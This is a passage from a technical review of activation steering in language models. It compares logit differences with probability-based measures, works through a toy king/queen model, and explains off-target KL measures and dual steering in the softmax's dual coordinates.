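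All three tables give ranks without probabilities, so "queen" could be in first place with a probability of 0.9 or 0.1. The ranks also don't show how much probability went to tokens outside the top five. They do show that steering can change the model's most likely next word, which can't be established from logit differences for two chosen pairs alone.

### Steering with and without the covariance matrix

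The 2023 experiment doesn't compare this method with the simpler method of adding the concept direction γ̄_W itself. In LLaMA-2, the two might give similar results for many concepts, because the dot product also made most separable concepts nearly orthogonal. The toy model shows what can happen when separable concepts aren't nearly orthogonal under the dot product.

The toy model's gender step is (2, 0), and its context vector is (−1, −1). The recipe gives a steering vector of (0.456, −0.456). With a strength of 4.38, this adds 2·(1, −1) to the context vector. Adding the raw gender step (2, 0) instead has the same effect on queen/king:

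| Steering | New context vector | queen/king | King/king | Queen/queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (−1, −1) | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| add 2·(1, −1) | (1, −3) | +2 | −2 | −2 |
| add (2, 0) | (1, −1) | +2 | 0 | 0 |

The entries in the last three columns are logit differences. Both methods raise queen/king from −2 to +2, so "queen" goes from 0.135 times as probable as "king" to 7.4 times as probable. With the recipe's vector, King/king stays at −2, as Theorem 2.5 predicts. With the raw direction, King/king rises to 0, so "King" becomes as probable as "king" although the aim was to change only gender.

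The 2023 test needs a second logit difference because measuring queen/king alone would not distinguish the two methods. On that test, the vector from the causal inner product is clearly better in the toy model. But none of these differences involves the neutral token, so they can't show how much probability it gains or loses. Park and colleagues objected in 2026 that logit differences are not probabilities.

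## Why a logit difference does not measure a change in probability

In 2026, Park and colleagues gave two reasons for objecting to the logit differences that three of them had used in 2023. First, the probabilities of two words can change a great deal while their logit difference stays the same, because the softmax also depends on every other token's logit. Second, a change in a logit difference is not proportional to the change in probability.

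The objection takes up only a few sentences, includes no derivation, and also applies to the 2024 paper on hierarchies. It is to using the odds between two words as a measure of what steering does to a model's output, not to the 2023 steering theorem itself.

Both reasons follow from one identity. If x is the logit difference between "queen" and "king", then

P(queen) = σ(x) × [P(king) + P(queen)].

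x determines the first factor, which is the probability of "queen" given that the next token is one of the two words, but x gives no information about the second factor, which is the probability that the next token is either of those words.

### Equal logit changes between two words

Suppose that "king" and "queen" are the only tokens, so that the second factor is 1. The probability of "queen" is then p = σ(x), and its slope is

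dp/dx = p(1 − p).

The slope is 0.25 when the words are equally likely, and it approaches zero as either word becomes certain. The effect of adding 2 to the logit difference therefore depends on the starting point:

| Logit difference | Probability before | Probability after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| −8 to −6 | 0.0003 | 0.0025 | 0.2 |
| −2 to 0 | 0.119 | 0.500 | 38 |
| −1 to 1 | 0.269 | 0.731 | 46 |
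| 4 to 6 | 0.982 | 0.998 | 1.6 |

Every context in the 2023 plot has an arrow of the same length, but these arrows can represent very different changes in probability. If steering adds 5 to the logit difference, the target word's probability rises from 0.27 to 0.98 in a context that starts at −1, but only from 0.0003 to 0.05 in one that starts at −8, where "king" remains the more likely word.

Thresholds are also hard to choose because the same logit shift can change the probability by different amounts, depending on the starting point. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) counts steering as effective if the logit difference moves by at least 0.2 in the intended direction, but acknowledges that nobody has established how large a shift is meaningful. When only two words are compared, a shift of 0.2 changes each word's probability by at most 5 percentage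 points. Raising the logit difference from 4 to 4.2 changes it by 0.3 points.

The same curve appears in experiments on whole behaviours. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether it would say various statements, such as ones typical of a psychopath. The model answered yes or no. The researchers varied the number of example answers in the prompt, N, and the strength of a steering vector at an intermediate layer, m. They then fitted the formula

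log-odds of the persona's answer = b + am + gNᵏ,

where b, a, g and k are constants for each persona and k is less than 1. Steering and examples each add to the log-odds, so the probability follows an S-shaped curve in m.

Across five personas, the formula's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit correlated with the model's actual probabilities at 0.98 on average. It also predicted how many examples would make the persona's answer the more likely one, with a correlation of 0.97. Near that number of examples, a slight increase in steering could change the model's behaviour abruptly. With many examples in the prompt, the probability was close to its maximum at every strength, so steering hardly affected it.

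At the final layer, it follows from algebra that the log-odds are linear in the steering strength. At an intermediate layer, the evidence for linearity is empirical. Bigelow and colleagues found that it held for strengths between −3 and 3 for some personas and between −1.5 and 1.5 for others, but failed at larger strengths. Steering had no clear effect on Phi-4-mini-instruct. The formula also fits averages over many questions better than individual answers. Within these limits, the results support using log-odds to predict the effect of steering. They also show why the same shift in log-odds can change the probability a lot in one prompt and very little in another.

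### When other tokens take the probability

With more than two tokens, the second factor can change too. If we add a vector v with strength t, the log-probability of token y is

log P(y | λ + tv) = (λ + tv)·γ(y) − A(λ + tv).

Since the slope of A is the average token vector, differentiating with respect to t gives

d log P(y)/dt = v·γ(y) − Σ P(y′) v·γ(y′).

The first term is the rate at which the logit of y rises, and the second is the average rate over all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. A token gains probability only if its logit rises faster than this average. With two tokens, where one logit rises at a rate of 1 and the other stays still, the average is p, and the rule reduces to the slope p(1 − p). *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (2026) contains a short proof of the same rule for any change in the logits.

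Adding the toy model's gender steering vector, (1, −1), once and then again gives:

| Steps | Context vector | queen/king | King/king | P(king) | P(queen) | P(neutral) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−1, −1) | −2 | −2 | 0.775 | 0.105 | 0.0007 |
| 1 | (0, −2) | 0 | −2 | 0.379 | 0.379 | 0.139 |
| 2 | (1, −3) | +2 | −2 | 0.006 | 0.047 | 0.940 |

Both logit differences behave exactly as the 2023 theorem predicts, but after two steps "queen" is less likely than before steering, and the neutral token has a probability of 94%.

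The logits of "king" and "King" don't change, those of "queen" and "Queen" rise by 2 per step, and that of the neutral token rises by 6. At the start, the neutral token has almost no probability, so the probability-weighted average of these rates is only 0.24 and the probability of "queen" rises. The average is 1.70 after one step. The probability of "queen" peaks at 0.383 after about 1.07 steps, when the average reaches 2, and then falls. After two steps the average is 5.74.

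King/king stays at −2 throughout, yet both words become about 122 times less likely.

The toy model is an extreme case because of the neutral token's position. A neutral token can also gain probability even if its own logit doesn't rise. If "king" has nearly all the probability, the weighted average is close to the rate for "king", so when steering lowers the logit of "king", every token whose logit stays the same gains probability. This may be why "em" and "r" moved to the top of the list for one of the 2023 contexts at an intermediate strength, before "queen" overtook them.

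Park and colleagues saw probability shift to a neutral token in Gemma-3-4B. The text ended with "what it costs US taxpayers to build and", and they wanted to replace verbs such as "maintain" with third-person forms such as "maintains". As they increased the strength, a significant share of the probability went to "to", which is neither a base verb nor a third-person form. The example shows that this can happen in a real model, but not how much probability would shift under the 2023 method, because they added a probe's coefficients to the context vector without converting them with the causal inner product.

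### How probabilities depend on steering strength

In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) work out the effect of steering at every strength in a simplified model. They divide the vocabulary into separate sets of tokens, one for each concept. They assume that each context contains tokens from only one concept, that a token is more likely after a context from its own concept than after one from another concept, and that the model has learned the probabilities in its training data perfectly. The steering vector is the average context vector for the target concept minus the average for other contexts.

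Adding this vector with strength t changes the logit of token z by tM(z), apart from a constant that is the same for all tokens. M(z) is the average log-probability of z in the target contexts minus its average in the others. It plays the same role as the rates 0, 2 and 6 in the toy model, and the softmax rule then determines the rest:

- The tokens with the highest M become steadily more likely as the strength increases.
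- The tokens with the lowest M become steadily less likely.
- Every other token rises to a single peak and then falls.

Tokens outside the target concept reach their peak probability at a lower strength than tokens inside it. The target concept's total probability keeps rising along an S-shaped curve, even while the probabilities of most of its individual tokens are falling.

The toy model doesn't behave this way, because its neutral token has the highest rate and eventually displaces the female words. The theory's assumptions exclude this case. Every target token has a positive M, but a token outside the target concept is never more likely in the target contexts than in the others, so its M can't be positive. The theory explains why too much steering can reduce the output to a few words, but it assumes that those words belong to the target concept.

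Experiments on eleven language models mostly agreed with the theory. The researchers steered towards twelve concepts, including joy, evil and mathematics, usually at a middle layer. They plotted the probabilities of tokens that were among the most likely at a very high steering strength. Most rose and then fell as the strength increased, while a few kept rising. At that very high strength, the likely words included "happiness" and "laughter" for joy, and "terror" and "deadly" for evil. This is better than the toy model's outcome, but a model that can write only a few such words is of little use.

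To measure the target concept, they sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts and had another model, Gemma 3 12B, judge whether each completion expressed the concept. The proportion that did mostly followed an S-shaped curve. In some of the exceptions, a hyphen or full stop served as the neutral token. It became the most likely token, and the output degenerated.

The theory also gives the cost of a small amount of steering. The cross-entropy, which measures how poorly the model predicts its training text, rises by approximately

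½t² × (average variance of M(z) under the model's predictions).

The log-odds of a target word against another word change in proportion to the strength t, but for small t the cross-entropy rises in proportion to t². In the experiments, the cross-entropy rose as t moved away from zero in either direction, as predicted, and levelled off at very high strengths. Normalization layers in a real transformer limit the size of the vector that reaches the output. When the intervention is at an intermediate layer, the logits approach fixed values that don't depend on the prompt as the strength grows, so logit differences also level off.

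Under Theorem 2.5 of the 2023 paper, only the odds within a pair stay constant. Taimeskhanov and colleagues read the theorem as a prediction that the probabilities of off-target concepts stay constant, and they write that their result "slightly disagrees" with it. Because the theorem covers only the odds, it can be right even if the steering-strength results are right too.

### The case for logit differences

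The normalizer cancels in a logit difference, which is why the difference does not measure a change in probability. The cancellation is also useful, because the same fixed vector can be used to compute the difference between two given tokens in every context. *MetaSteer* (2026) uses this to explain why training a model to prefer one completion to another can act along a single direction.

A fixed vector also lets researchers divide an effect among a network's components. The internal vector of a transformer is a sum of contributions from components such as attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. Apart from the final normalization, each contribution adds a definite amount to the logit difference. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a text in which John and Mary go to the store and John gives a bottle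 of milk to someone. A component that always lowers the logit of a repeated name by 1 raises the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" by 1, but its effect on the probability of "Mary" depends on the other components.

In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) used this additivity to find attention heads that respond to evidence. They gave Pythia-410M sequences containing different numbers of two symbols and measured the logit difference between two possible answers. They first ranked the heads by the dot product of each head's output with the difference between the answers' token vectors. Because later layers and the final normalization are nonlinear, these dot products may not add up to the true effect, so they also disabled heads and measured the result. Disabling between 1 and 12 heads removed 66–92% of the effect of the symbol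 counts.

Li and colleagues then measured the model's accuracy on ordinary sentences, where it had to decide which of two states more reports supported. They disabled eight heads that they had chosen on the symbol task with the help of the logit difference, and accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points. Disabling random heads from the same layers lowered it by only 0.8 points, which showed that the chosen heads mattered for correct answers.

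A logit difference can also be large when the change in probability is small. *Forbidden Facts* (2023) points out that raising a token's probability from 99% to 99.9999% requires its logit to rise by 9.22 if the others stay fixed, although the probability rises by less than one percentage point. Such a small change in probability can still matter in practice. If a model has a 1% chance of an error at each token, independently of the others, a passage of 100 tokens has a 63% chance of containing at least one error. If the chance at each token is one in a million, the chance for the passage is 0.01%.

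The same compression occurs near zero. A component that lowers the logit of an already unlikely answer has almost no effect on its probability, so a search based on probabilities can miss it. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) uses both measures partly for this reason. The choice of measure can also affect which parts of a model appear important. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) tested this in GPT-2 XL by replacing activations from one text with those from another. The position of the subject's last word seemed considerably more important for recalling facts when measured by probability than by logit difference.

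In *Rule vs. Consequence*, Shi (2026) chose log-odds for a steering experiment because the models' moral judgments were often close to certain. The probability of "Acceptable" was below 0.1 in 59% of the test examples. Shi argues that this makes shifts in probability negligible, but that depends on how far below 0.1 the probabilities were. With only two possible answers, adding 2 to the log-odds raises a probability of 0.1 to 0.45, but raises a probability of 0.001 only to 0.007.

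Shi's measure groups "Acceptable", "Yes" and their lower-case forms on one side and the four opposite answers on the other, so it doesn't depend on a single choice of word. The normalizer still cancels, however, so the measure can't detect probability that moves to other tokens. Steering Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct changed the log-odds by 0.6 to 2.9 on average, depending on the type of question, and raised accuracy from 61.3% to 65.0%. The change in log-odds doesn't determine the change in accuracy, because moving all answers towards "acceptable" corrects some judgments and makes others wrong.

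### Weaknesses that defenders accept

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several measures and say they trust the logit difference most when the measures disagree. But they warn that it can improve when an intervention damages the model. If a model gives the wrong answer a much higher probability than the right one, any intervention that makes its predictions more uniform will shrink that gap and appear to help the right answer. In the toy model, setting the context vector to (0, 0) raises queen/king from −2 to 0, just as one step of steering does, but it does this by making all five tokens equally likely. Checking King/king would reveal the problem in this case, because it also rises to 0. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking each answer's own logit or log-probability.

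The logit difference is also a poor fit for tasks with more than one right answer. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, studied which components of GPT-2 Small are responsible for twelve tasks. In one, the model has to complete a sentence such as "The plan lasted from the year 1760 to the year 17" with any number above 60. They added the probabilities of the valid endings and subtracted those of the invalid ones, because comparing two particular endings would be only an approximation. They also reported differences in probability for tasks where other tokens might receive a disproportionate share of the probability.

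Even the difference between two probabilities omits how large each one is. In the toy model, P(queen) − P(king) goes from −0.67 to 0 and then to 0.04. The last value correctly shows that steering gives "queen" only a small lead, but a model that assigns 0.52 to "queen" and 0.48 to "king" would have the same difference. We need the separate probabilities to see that the toy model has almost stopped using either word.

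### Choosing a measure for the question

When only two options matter, their logit difference determines their probabilities exactly. *Where Paths Split* (2026) uses this relation to set the strength of steering between two approaches to moral reasoning. For example, probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 require a logit difference of log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. If other tokens have substantial probability, the same difference determines only the ratio of the two probabilities, 7 to 3.

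| Question | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Which of two words does the model favour, and by what ratio? | Logit difference |
| How much does a component add to that preference? | Logit difference, checked by disabling the component |
| How often will the model write "queen"? | Probability of "queen" |
| How often will it express a concept that many words can convey? | Total probability of those words, or judgments of sampled text |
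| What else did steering change? | A comparison of the whole output distribution |

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) addresses the first question by comparing the logits of two answer tokens with and without steering. The 2023 king/queen plot also addresses this question, and a logit difference is the right way to test Theorem 2.5. But testing the 2023 paper's broader description of how steering affects the probabilities of concepts requires the last three measures in the table.

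## Measuring the effect on the whole output distribution

Researchers can measure the side effects of steering only after they specify what it should leave unchanged. Park and colleagues (2026) describe an ideal intervention and propose measures of how far a real one departs from it.

### The ideal intervention

Suppose that after "He is my" a model gives "father" a probability of 0.54, "mother" 0.06 and the neutral token "friend" 0.40. An ideal intervention on male⇒female moves probability only from "father" to "mother". The result could be 0.06 for "father" and 0.54 for "mother", with "friend" still at 0.40. If the model also gave some probability to "uncle" and "aunt", the total for those two words should stay the same.

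This requirement is stronger than the 2023 steering theorem, which keeps the odds of "Queen" against "queen" constant but doesn't limit how much probability neutral tokens can gain. Even a model's natural response to a changed prompt could violate it, since replacing "He" with "She" might well make "friend" more or less likely. The requirement is therefore a convention about what counts as a side effect.

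### Concept-factorizable distributions

Definition 3.1 of the 2026 paper states the idea formally. Let yᵢ⁰ and yᵢ¹ be the two words of pair i. A prediction P is concept-factorizable with respect to a concept W if

P(yᵢʷ) = P^W(w) · P^Z(zᵢ) for the words in the pairs, and P(y) = P^Z(z_y) for neutral tokens.

The concept distribution P^W has one probability for each value of W. The off-target distribution P^Z has one for each pair of tokens (such as "parent" for "father" and "mother") and one for each neutral token. In the example, P^W is 0.9 for male and 0.1 for female, and P^Z is 0.6 for "parent" and 0.4 for "friend". The ideal intervention changes P^W but not P^Z.

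The definition requires the odds of the second word against the first to be the same in every pair, which means λ·(γ(yᵢ¹) − γ(yᵢ⁰)) must have the same value for all i. The toy model meets this condition at every λ because both of its gender steps are (2, 0). Adding "actor" and "actress", whose step is (3, 0), would break it. Pairs that share a direction exactly can therefore still violate the definition if their steps differ in length.

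Real predictions also violate it. For "Long live the", LLaMA-2 ranked "king" above "King" but "Queen" above "queen", so no single probability of capitalization fits both pairs. The violation matters less when grammar determines the word's form. After "I don't want to", nearly every verb takes its base form, so the probability of the base form is close to 1 in each pair even if the log-odds differ.

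Park and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may fail. They use it to prove a theorem about their steering method, but their measures don't depend on it, because they compute P^Z(zᵢ) by adding the probabilities of the two words in the pair.

### Four measures

Let λ₀ be the context vector before steering and λ the one after it.

1. **Concept probability** is the share of the pairs' probability that belongs to the target words: Σ P(yᵢ¹ | λ) / Σ [P(yᵢ⁰ | λ) + P(yᵢ¹ | λ)]. It measures success, and steering should bring it close to 1.
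2. **Pair mass** is the denominator of that fraction, m(λ) = Σ [P(yᵢ⁰ | λ) + P(yᵢ¹ | λ)]. It should stay constant. A fall means that probability has leaked to neutral tokens.
3. **Off-target KL** is D(P^Z_λ₀ ‖ P^Z_λ) = Σ P^Z_λ₀(z) log [P^Z_λ₀(z) / P^Z_λ(z)]. It also covers movement from one pair to another and from one neutral token to another.
4. **Rank change** is Σ P^Z_λ₀(z) · |1/r_λ(z) − 1/r_λ₀(z)|, where r(z) is the rank of z in the off-target distribution. The order of the entries can change a good deal even when the KL divergence is small. Because the ranks are inverted, a fall from first place to second counts for 0.5 and a fall from tenth to eleventh for 0.009.

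Multiplying the concept probability by the pair mass gives the probability that the next token is a target word. A high concept probability is therefore of little use if the pair mass is small.

The KL divergence between the complete predictions would be a poor measure of side effects because it includes the intended change. For concept-factorizable predictions, it splits into two parts:

D(P_λ₀ ‖ P_λ) = m(λ₀) · D(P^W_λ₀ ‖ P^W_λ) + D(P^Z_λ₀ ‖ P^Z_λ).

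The first part is the change in the concept, and the second is the off-target KL.

When predictions are not factorizable, the concept probability is an average over pairs, weighted by each pair's total, so it can rise without any change inside a pair. Suppose two pairs have a total of 0.5 each, and the target word has 10% of the first pair and 90% of the second. If steering shifts the totals to 0.1 and 0.9 but keeps the odds within each pair the same, the concept probability rises from 0.5 to 0.82. The off-target KL of 0.51 detects this shift. But if steering moved all the probability of "father" to "mother" and left "uncle" and "aunt" unchanged, the three off-target measures would all show a perfect result, because each pair would keep its total.

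### Scores for the toy model

The pairs for male⇒female in the toy model are "king"/"queen" and "King"/"Queen". Adding the gender steering vector (1, −1) once and then again gives these scores, with natural logarithms:

| Steps | Concept probability | Pair mass | Off-target KL | Rank change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.999 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.861 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.060 | 2.80 | 0.46 |

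The probability that the next token is "queen" or "Queen" rises from 0.12 to 0.43 after the first step, then falls to 0.05 after the second because the pairs have lost nearly all their probability. By concept probability alone, the second step is still a success. The full KL divergence after two steps is 4.32, of which 1.52 is the intended change and 2.80 is off-target.

The neutral token's terms contribute almost nothing to the last two columns because both measures weight each entry by its probability before steering. The scores are large because the pairs lost so much probability. For example, "king" and "queen" together fall from first place to second, which accounts for 0.44 of the 0.46.

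In this example, no steering method could reach a concept probability of 0.88 with an off-target KL of zero. Only the context vector (1, −3), which the two steps lead to, gives that probability while keeping the two pairs in their original proportion, and it gives the neutral token 94% of the probability. The lowest possible off-target KL therefore depends on the model's token vectors as well as on the steering method.

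### Comparing methods at the same concept probability

Off-target change usually grows with steering strength, so a method that hardly changes the concept will appear to have few side effects. Suppose we compare the vector (1, −1) with the raw concept direction, (1, 0):

| Concept probability | Off-target KL, adding (1, −1) | Off-target KL, adding (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (one step) | 0.15 | 0.26 |
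| 0.88 (two steps) | 2.80 | 3.54 |

The raw direction is worse at both levels. But comparing one step of it with two steps of (1, −1) gives 0.26 against 2.80, which makes the raw direction look about ten times better. Scaling the two vectors to the same length would not solve this, because length depends on the coordinates.

Park and colleagues therefore plot each off-target measure against the concept probability. They divide the range of concept probabilities into bins, average each context's scores within a bin, and then average over contexts. They stop once the concept probability reaches 0.9999, because beyond that point the prediction usually collapses onto a single token. If a method never reaches a given concept probability in some context, that context can't contribute to the comparison at that level. If one method reaches 0.9 in only half the contexts, those are probably the easier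 half, so the share of contexts in which each method reaches a level should appear next to the scores.

The same principle applies to generated text. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models, varying the strength of each method and plotting its average side effects against how clearly the text expressed the concept. The baseline was a short instruction in the prompt. No method that steered internal vectors expressed the concept more clearly than this baseline without larger side effects. Some of these methods had beaten the same baseline on an earlier benchmark that covered fewer side effects. However, the average gives equal weight to eleven side effects, and the methods ranked differently on different side effects.

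### Off-target KL over neutral tokens only

Some experiments on intermediate layers use a different definition of off-target KL. It leaves out the pairs, rescales the probabilities of the neutral tokens so that they add up to 1, and compares the rescaled distributions before and after steering:

D_neutral = Σ Q_λ₀(y) log [Q_λ₀(y) / Q_λ(y)], where Q_λ(y) = P(y | λ) / (1 − m(λ)).

The sum runs over neutral tokens. The toy model has only one, so its rescaled probability is always 1 and D_neutral is always 0, however much probability the token gains. With more neutral tokens, D_neutral is also 0 whenever all their probabilities grow by the same factor, because the rescaling cancels that factor. D_neutral therefore doesn't measure how much probability moves from the pairs to the neutral tokens as a group.

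The two definitions are related by

D(P^Z_λ₀ ‖ P^Z_λ) = d(m₀ ‖ m) + m₀ · D_pairs + (1 − m₀) · D_neutral.

Here m₀ and m are the pair mass before and after steering, and d(m₀ ‖ m) is the KL divergence between the two-way splits into pairs and neutral tokens. D_pairs rescales the pairs' totals to add up to 1, then compares them with one another. In the toy model, the first term is 2.80 and the other two are zero.

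D_neutral can approximate the whole sum if the concept's pairs start with little probability, but researchers usually choose contexts in which the pairs have high probability. Park and colleagues kept a context only if its three most likely next tokens all belonged to the concept's pairs and had a combined probability of at least 0.7. In such contexts, D_neutral has a weight of at most 0.3 in the formula.

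The narrower definition does detect a change when one neutral token gains more than the others, as "to" probably did in the Gemma example. It is a legitimate way to measure whether steering distorts the proportions among unrelated words, but it must be reported with the pair mass.

### Choosing the pairs

All four measures depend on the list of pairs. For the language experiments, Park and colleagues collected the tokens that Gemma-3-4B was likely to produce after phrases that usually precede a verb. They then used Anthropic's Claude to find the base form of each verb and generate its counterparts, such as its past tense or French translation. This gave more than 300 pairs.

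A pair missing from the list counts as two neutral tokens, so an intended change in that pair looks like a side effect. If the toy model's list contained only "king" and "queen", even an ideal intervention that raised the concept probability to 0.88 would have an off-target KL of 0.18, because probability would also move from "King" to "Queen". Park and colleagues argue that leaving out rare tokens makes little difference, which is reasonable if those tokens stay rare, but steering can make an unlisted word likely. For example, steering brought "lady" and "woman" into LLaMA-2's top five. If they were not on the list, their gains in probability would lower the pair mass.

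The English words "buy" and "purchase" both translate to the French "acheter". Two separate pairs would count "acheter" twice, so the researchers merged all three words into one entry of the off-target distribution. As a result, the measures don't register a shift from "buy" to "purchase", even though a user might consider it a change of style.

Park and colleagues also tested steering in MetaCLIP-2, a model that matches captions with images. For dog⇒cat, they pair a picture of a dog and a bicycle with one of a cat and a bicycle. Some outputs have both values of the concept, such as a picture of a dog and a cat. This picture has no counterpart, so they treat it as neutral.

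The researchers added a small constant to the probabilities to keep the KL divergence stable when they are near zero. This also limits the penalty for nearly eliminating a token that used to be likely. They ranked only the tokens that fell within the top 99% of the probability at one or more sampled points along the steering path, rather than the whole vocabulary.

### Next-token measures and generated text

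The four measures describe a single prediction, which may not be the one that matters. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) identifies two ways the first token can fail to indicate a model's answer. The model may begin with "I believe the answer is" and answer later, or it may produce "A" as an ordinary word rather than as an option label.

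Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Agree to Disagree?*, compared the two approaches on pronouns. They gave six models texts that established a person's pronouns. In one test, they inserted each of four pronouns into a fixed sentence and checked which made the sentence most probable. In the other, they let the model write freely and took the first pronoun it used. In 20.2% of cases, the tests disagreed about whether the model had used the right pronoun. Some of this disagreement is probably chance, because the comparison used only one sampled text per case, and a model's samples often differed. People who read 2,400 of the generated texts also found behaviour that neither test covered, such as avoiding pronouns altogether. Concept probability has the same limitation, since it considers only the choice between listed words. Pair mass would show the avoidance, but only at the position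 where it is measured.

Tests on generated text can measure effects that have no list of pairs. Yang and colleagues scored fluency, mathematics and resistance to harmful requests, among other things. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering one behaviour changed others, for 67 behaviours in three models. Such tests can reveal damage that builds up over many tokens, but they don't show which tokens gained the probability that the intended words lost.

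Taimeskhanov and colleagues point out that the probability of a concept can change considerably while remaining too low for the concept to appear in samples. Their experiments used 384 completions at each steering strength. If steering raised the chance of a rare behaviour from 0.01% to 0.1% per completion, there would still be a 68% chance of seeing it in none of the 384 steered completions.

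## Steering in the softmax's dual coordinates

Off-target KL is used to evaluate steering methods, but Park and colleagues also used the KL divergence to design one, called dual steering. It raises a probe's score while changing the model's prediction as little as possible. To do this, it moves the average token vector, weighted by the model's current predicted probabilities, in a straight line, rather than the context vector.

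### KL divergence and the dual map

The method rests on the formula for the KL divergence in terms of the log-normalizer A. To derive it, we take the log ratio of a token's probabilities at two context vectors:

log [P(y | λ) / P(y | λ′)] = (λ − λ′)·γ(y) − A(λ) + A(λ′).

D(P_λ ‖ P_λ′) is the average of this ratio over tokens drawn from P_λ. Averaging replaces γ(y) with the average token vector, which equals ∇A(λ), so

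D(P_λ ‖ P_λ′) = A(λ′) − A(λ) − ∇A(λ)·(λ′ − λ).

*FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives this proof and also shows that the second derivatives of A form Cov[γ | λ], the covariance matrix of the token vectors under the current prediction. This matrix is also the Fisher information matrix. A variance is never negative, so A curves upwards, and the formula measures how far A rises above its tangent, a gap called a Bregman divergence. If A were ½λ·λ, the gap would be half the squared distance between λ and λ′, and the geometry would be Euclidean.

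The dual map sends a context vector to the average token vector:

φ(λ) = ∇A(λ) = Σ P(y | λ) γ(y).

In the toy model, the map from context vectors λ to dual coordinates φ sends (−1, −1) to (0.36, 0.12) and (0, 0) to (2.5, 0.5). If the differences between token vectors span the whole space, no two context vectors have the same φ, so we can label a prediction by either λ or φ. There is no simple formula for recovering λ from φ, but λ is the vector that maximizes λ·φ − A(λ).

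### Two ways to interpolate

Each set of coordinates defines its own straight line between two predictions. Primal interpolation follows one line by averaging the context vectors, and dual interpolation follows the other by averaging the dual coordinates. The two lines would coincide if the geometry were Euclidean.

Suppose there are only three tokens, in two dimensions and not on one line. One context gives "Paris" a probability of 0.80, "Berlin" 0.01 and "the" 0.19, and another context swaps the two cities. The midpoints are:

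| Token | Context 1 | Context 2 | Primal midpoint | Dual midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.405 |
| Berlin | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.405 |
| the | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.52 | 0.19 |

Averaging context vectors (primal interpolation) averages the logits, so each token's new probability is the square root of the product of its two original probabilities, rescaled. A token needs support from both contexts to get a high probability, which Park and colleagues compare to "and". Dual interpolation behaves like "or", because a token keeps a good share of its probability if either context supports it. They saw the same contrast in real models. Halfway between the captions "a black dog" and "a white dog", primal interpolation made a picture of a black-and-white dog much more likely than either caption did.

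They also prove that each midpoint solves a minimization problem. The primal midpoint minimizes the average of D(P_λ ‖ P₀) and D(P_λ ‖ P₁), where P₀ and P₁ are the predictions at the endpoints. This average is large if P_λ gives high probability to a token that P₀ or P₁ makes very unlikely. The dual midpoint minimizes the average of D(P₀ ‖ P_λ) and D(P₁ ‖ P_λ), which is large if P_λ gives very low probability to a token that P₀ or P₁ makes likely.

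Park and colleagues describe dual interpolation as a linear mixture of the two predictions. That description is exact in the three-token example, but a real model has far more tokens than dimensions and can't produce most mixtures. In that case, dual interpolation gives the prediction whose average token vector matches the mixture's. For example, take the toy model without its neutral token, and suppose one context predicts "king" and another "Queen", both almost with certainty. The average of their token vectors is (1.5, 0.5), which is also the average of all four words' vectors. The dual midpoint therefore gives each of the four words probability 0.25, including "queen" and "King", which neither context predicted.

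### Where to add a probe

A probe predicts a concept through P(W = 1 | λ) = σ(β·λ + b). The usual way to steer with it, which Park and colleagues call Euclidean steering, is to add its coefficients to the context vector:

λ_t = λ₀ + tβ.

Adding tβ to the context vector λ₀, for t > 0, raises the probe's score, but it treats a linear function as a displacement, which is the type mismatch they criticize. In an equivalent model with token vectors Bγ and context vectors B⁻ᵀλ, the probe's coefficients are Bβ. The same steering step there gives B⁻ᵀλ₀ + tBβ, which generally produces a different prediction from λ₀ + tβ in the original model, so the result of Euclidean steering depends on the coordinates.

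The dual coordinates are an average of token vectors, so they change to Bφ, by the same matrix as β. Park and colleagues therefore add the probe there:

φ(λ_t) = φ(λ₀) + tβ.

The resulting prediction is the same in all equivalent coordinate systems. The causal steering vector, Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄, is already a displacement, so the objection to Euclidean steering doesn't apply to it.

### The theorem

Theorem 3.1 of the 2026 paper compares all the context vectors at which the probe has a given score c. These form a hyperplane, β·λ = c. Suppose λ̂ is the point on it that minimizes D(P_λ₀ ‖ P_λ). The theorem has two parts:

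- φ(λ̂) = φ(λ₀) + tβ for some number t.
- If the probe is correct at every λ, and the predictions at λ₀ and everywhere on the hyperplane are concept-factorizable, then λ̂ also minimizes the off-target KL, D(P^Z_λ₀ ‖ P^Z_λ), on the hyperplane.

To prove the first part, we drop the terms of the KL formula that don't depend on λ, which leaves A(λ) − φ(λ₀)·λ. Let v be any direction within the hyperplane, so that β·v = 0. At the minimum, moving along v must leave this expression level, so

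(φ(λ̂) − φ(λ₀))·v = 0.

The change in φ is therefore orthogonal to every direction orthogonal to β, so it is a multiple of β. This conclusion holds for any vector β, whether or not it is a good probe.

For factorizable predictions, the total KL divergence is the change in the concept, weighted by the pair mass m(λ₀), plus the off-target KL. The second part of the theorem follows from this split. m(λ₀) depends only on the starting point, and the concept distribution P^W is constant on the hyperplane because the probe's score is c everywhere on it. The first term is therefore constant there, so minimizing the total KL is the same as minimizing the off-target KL.

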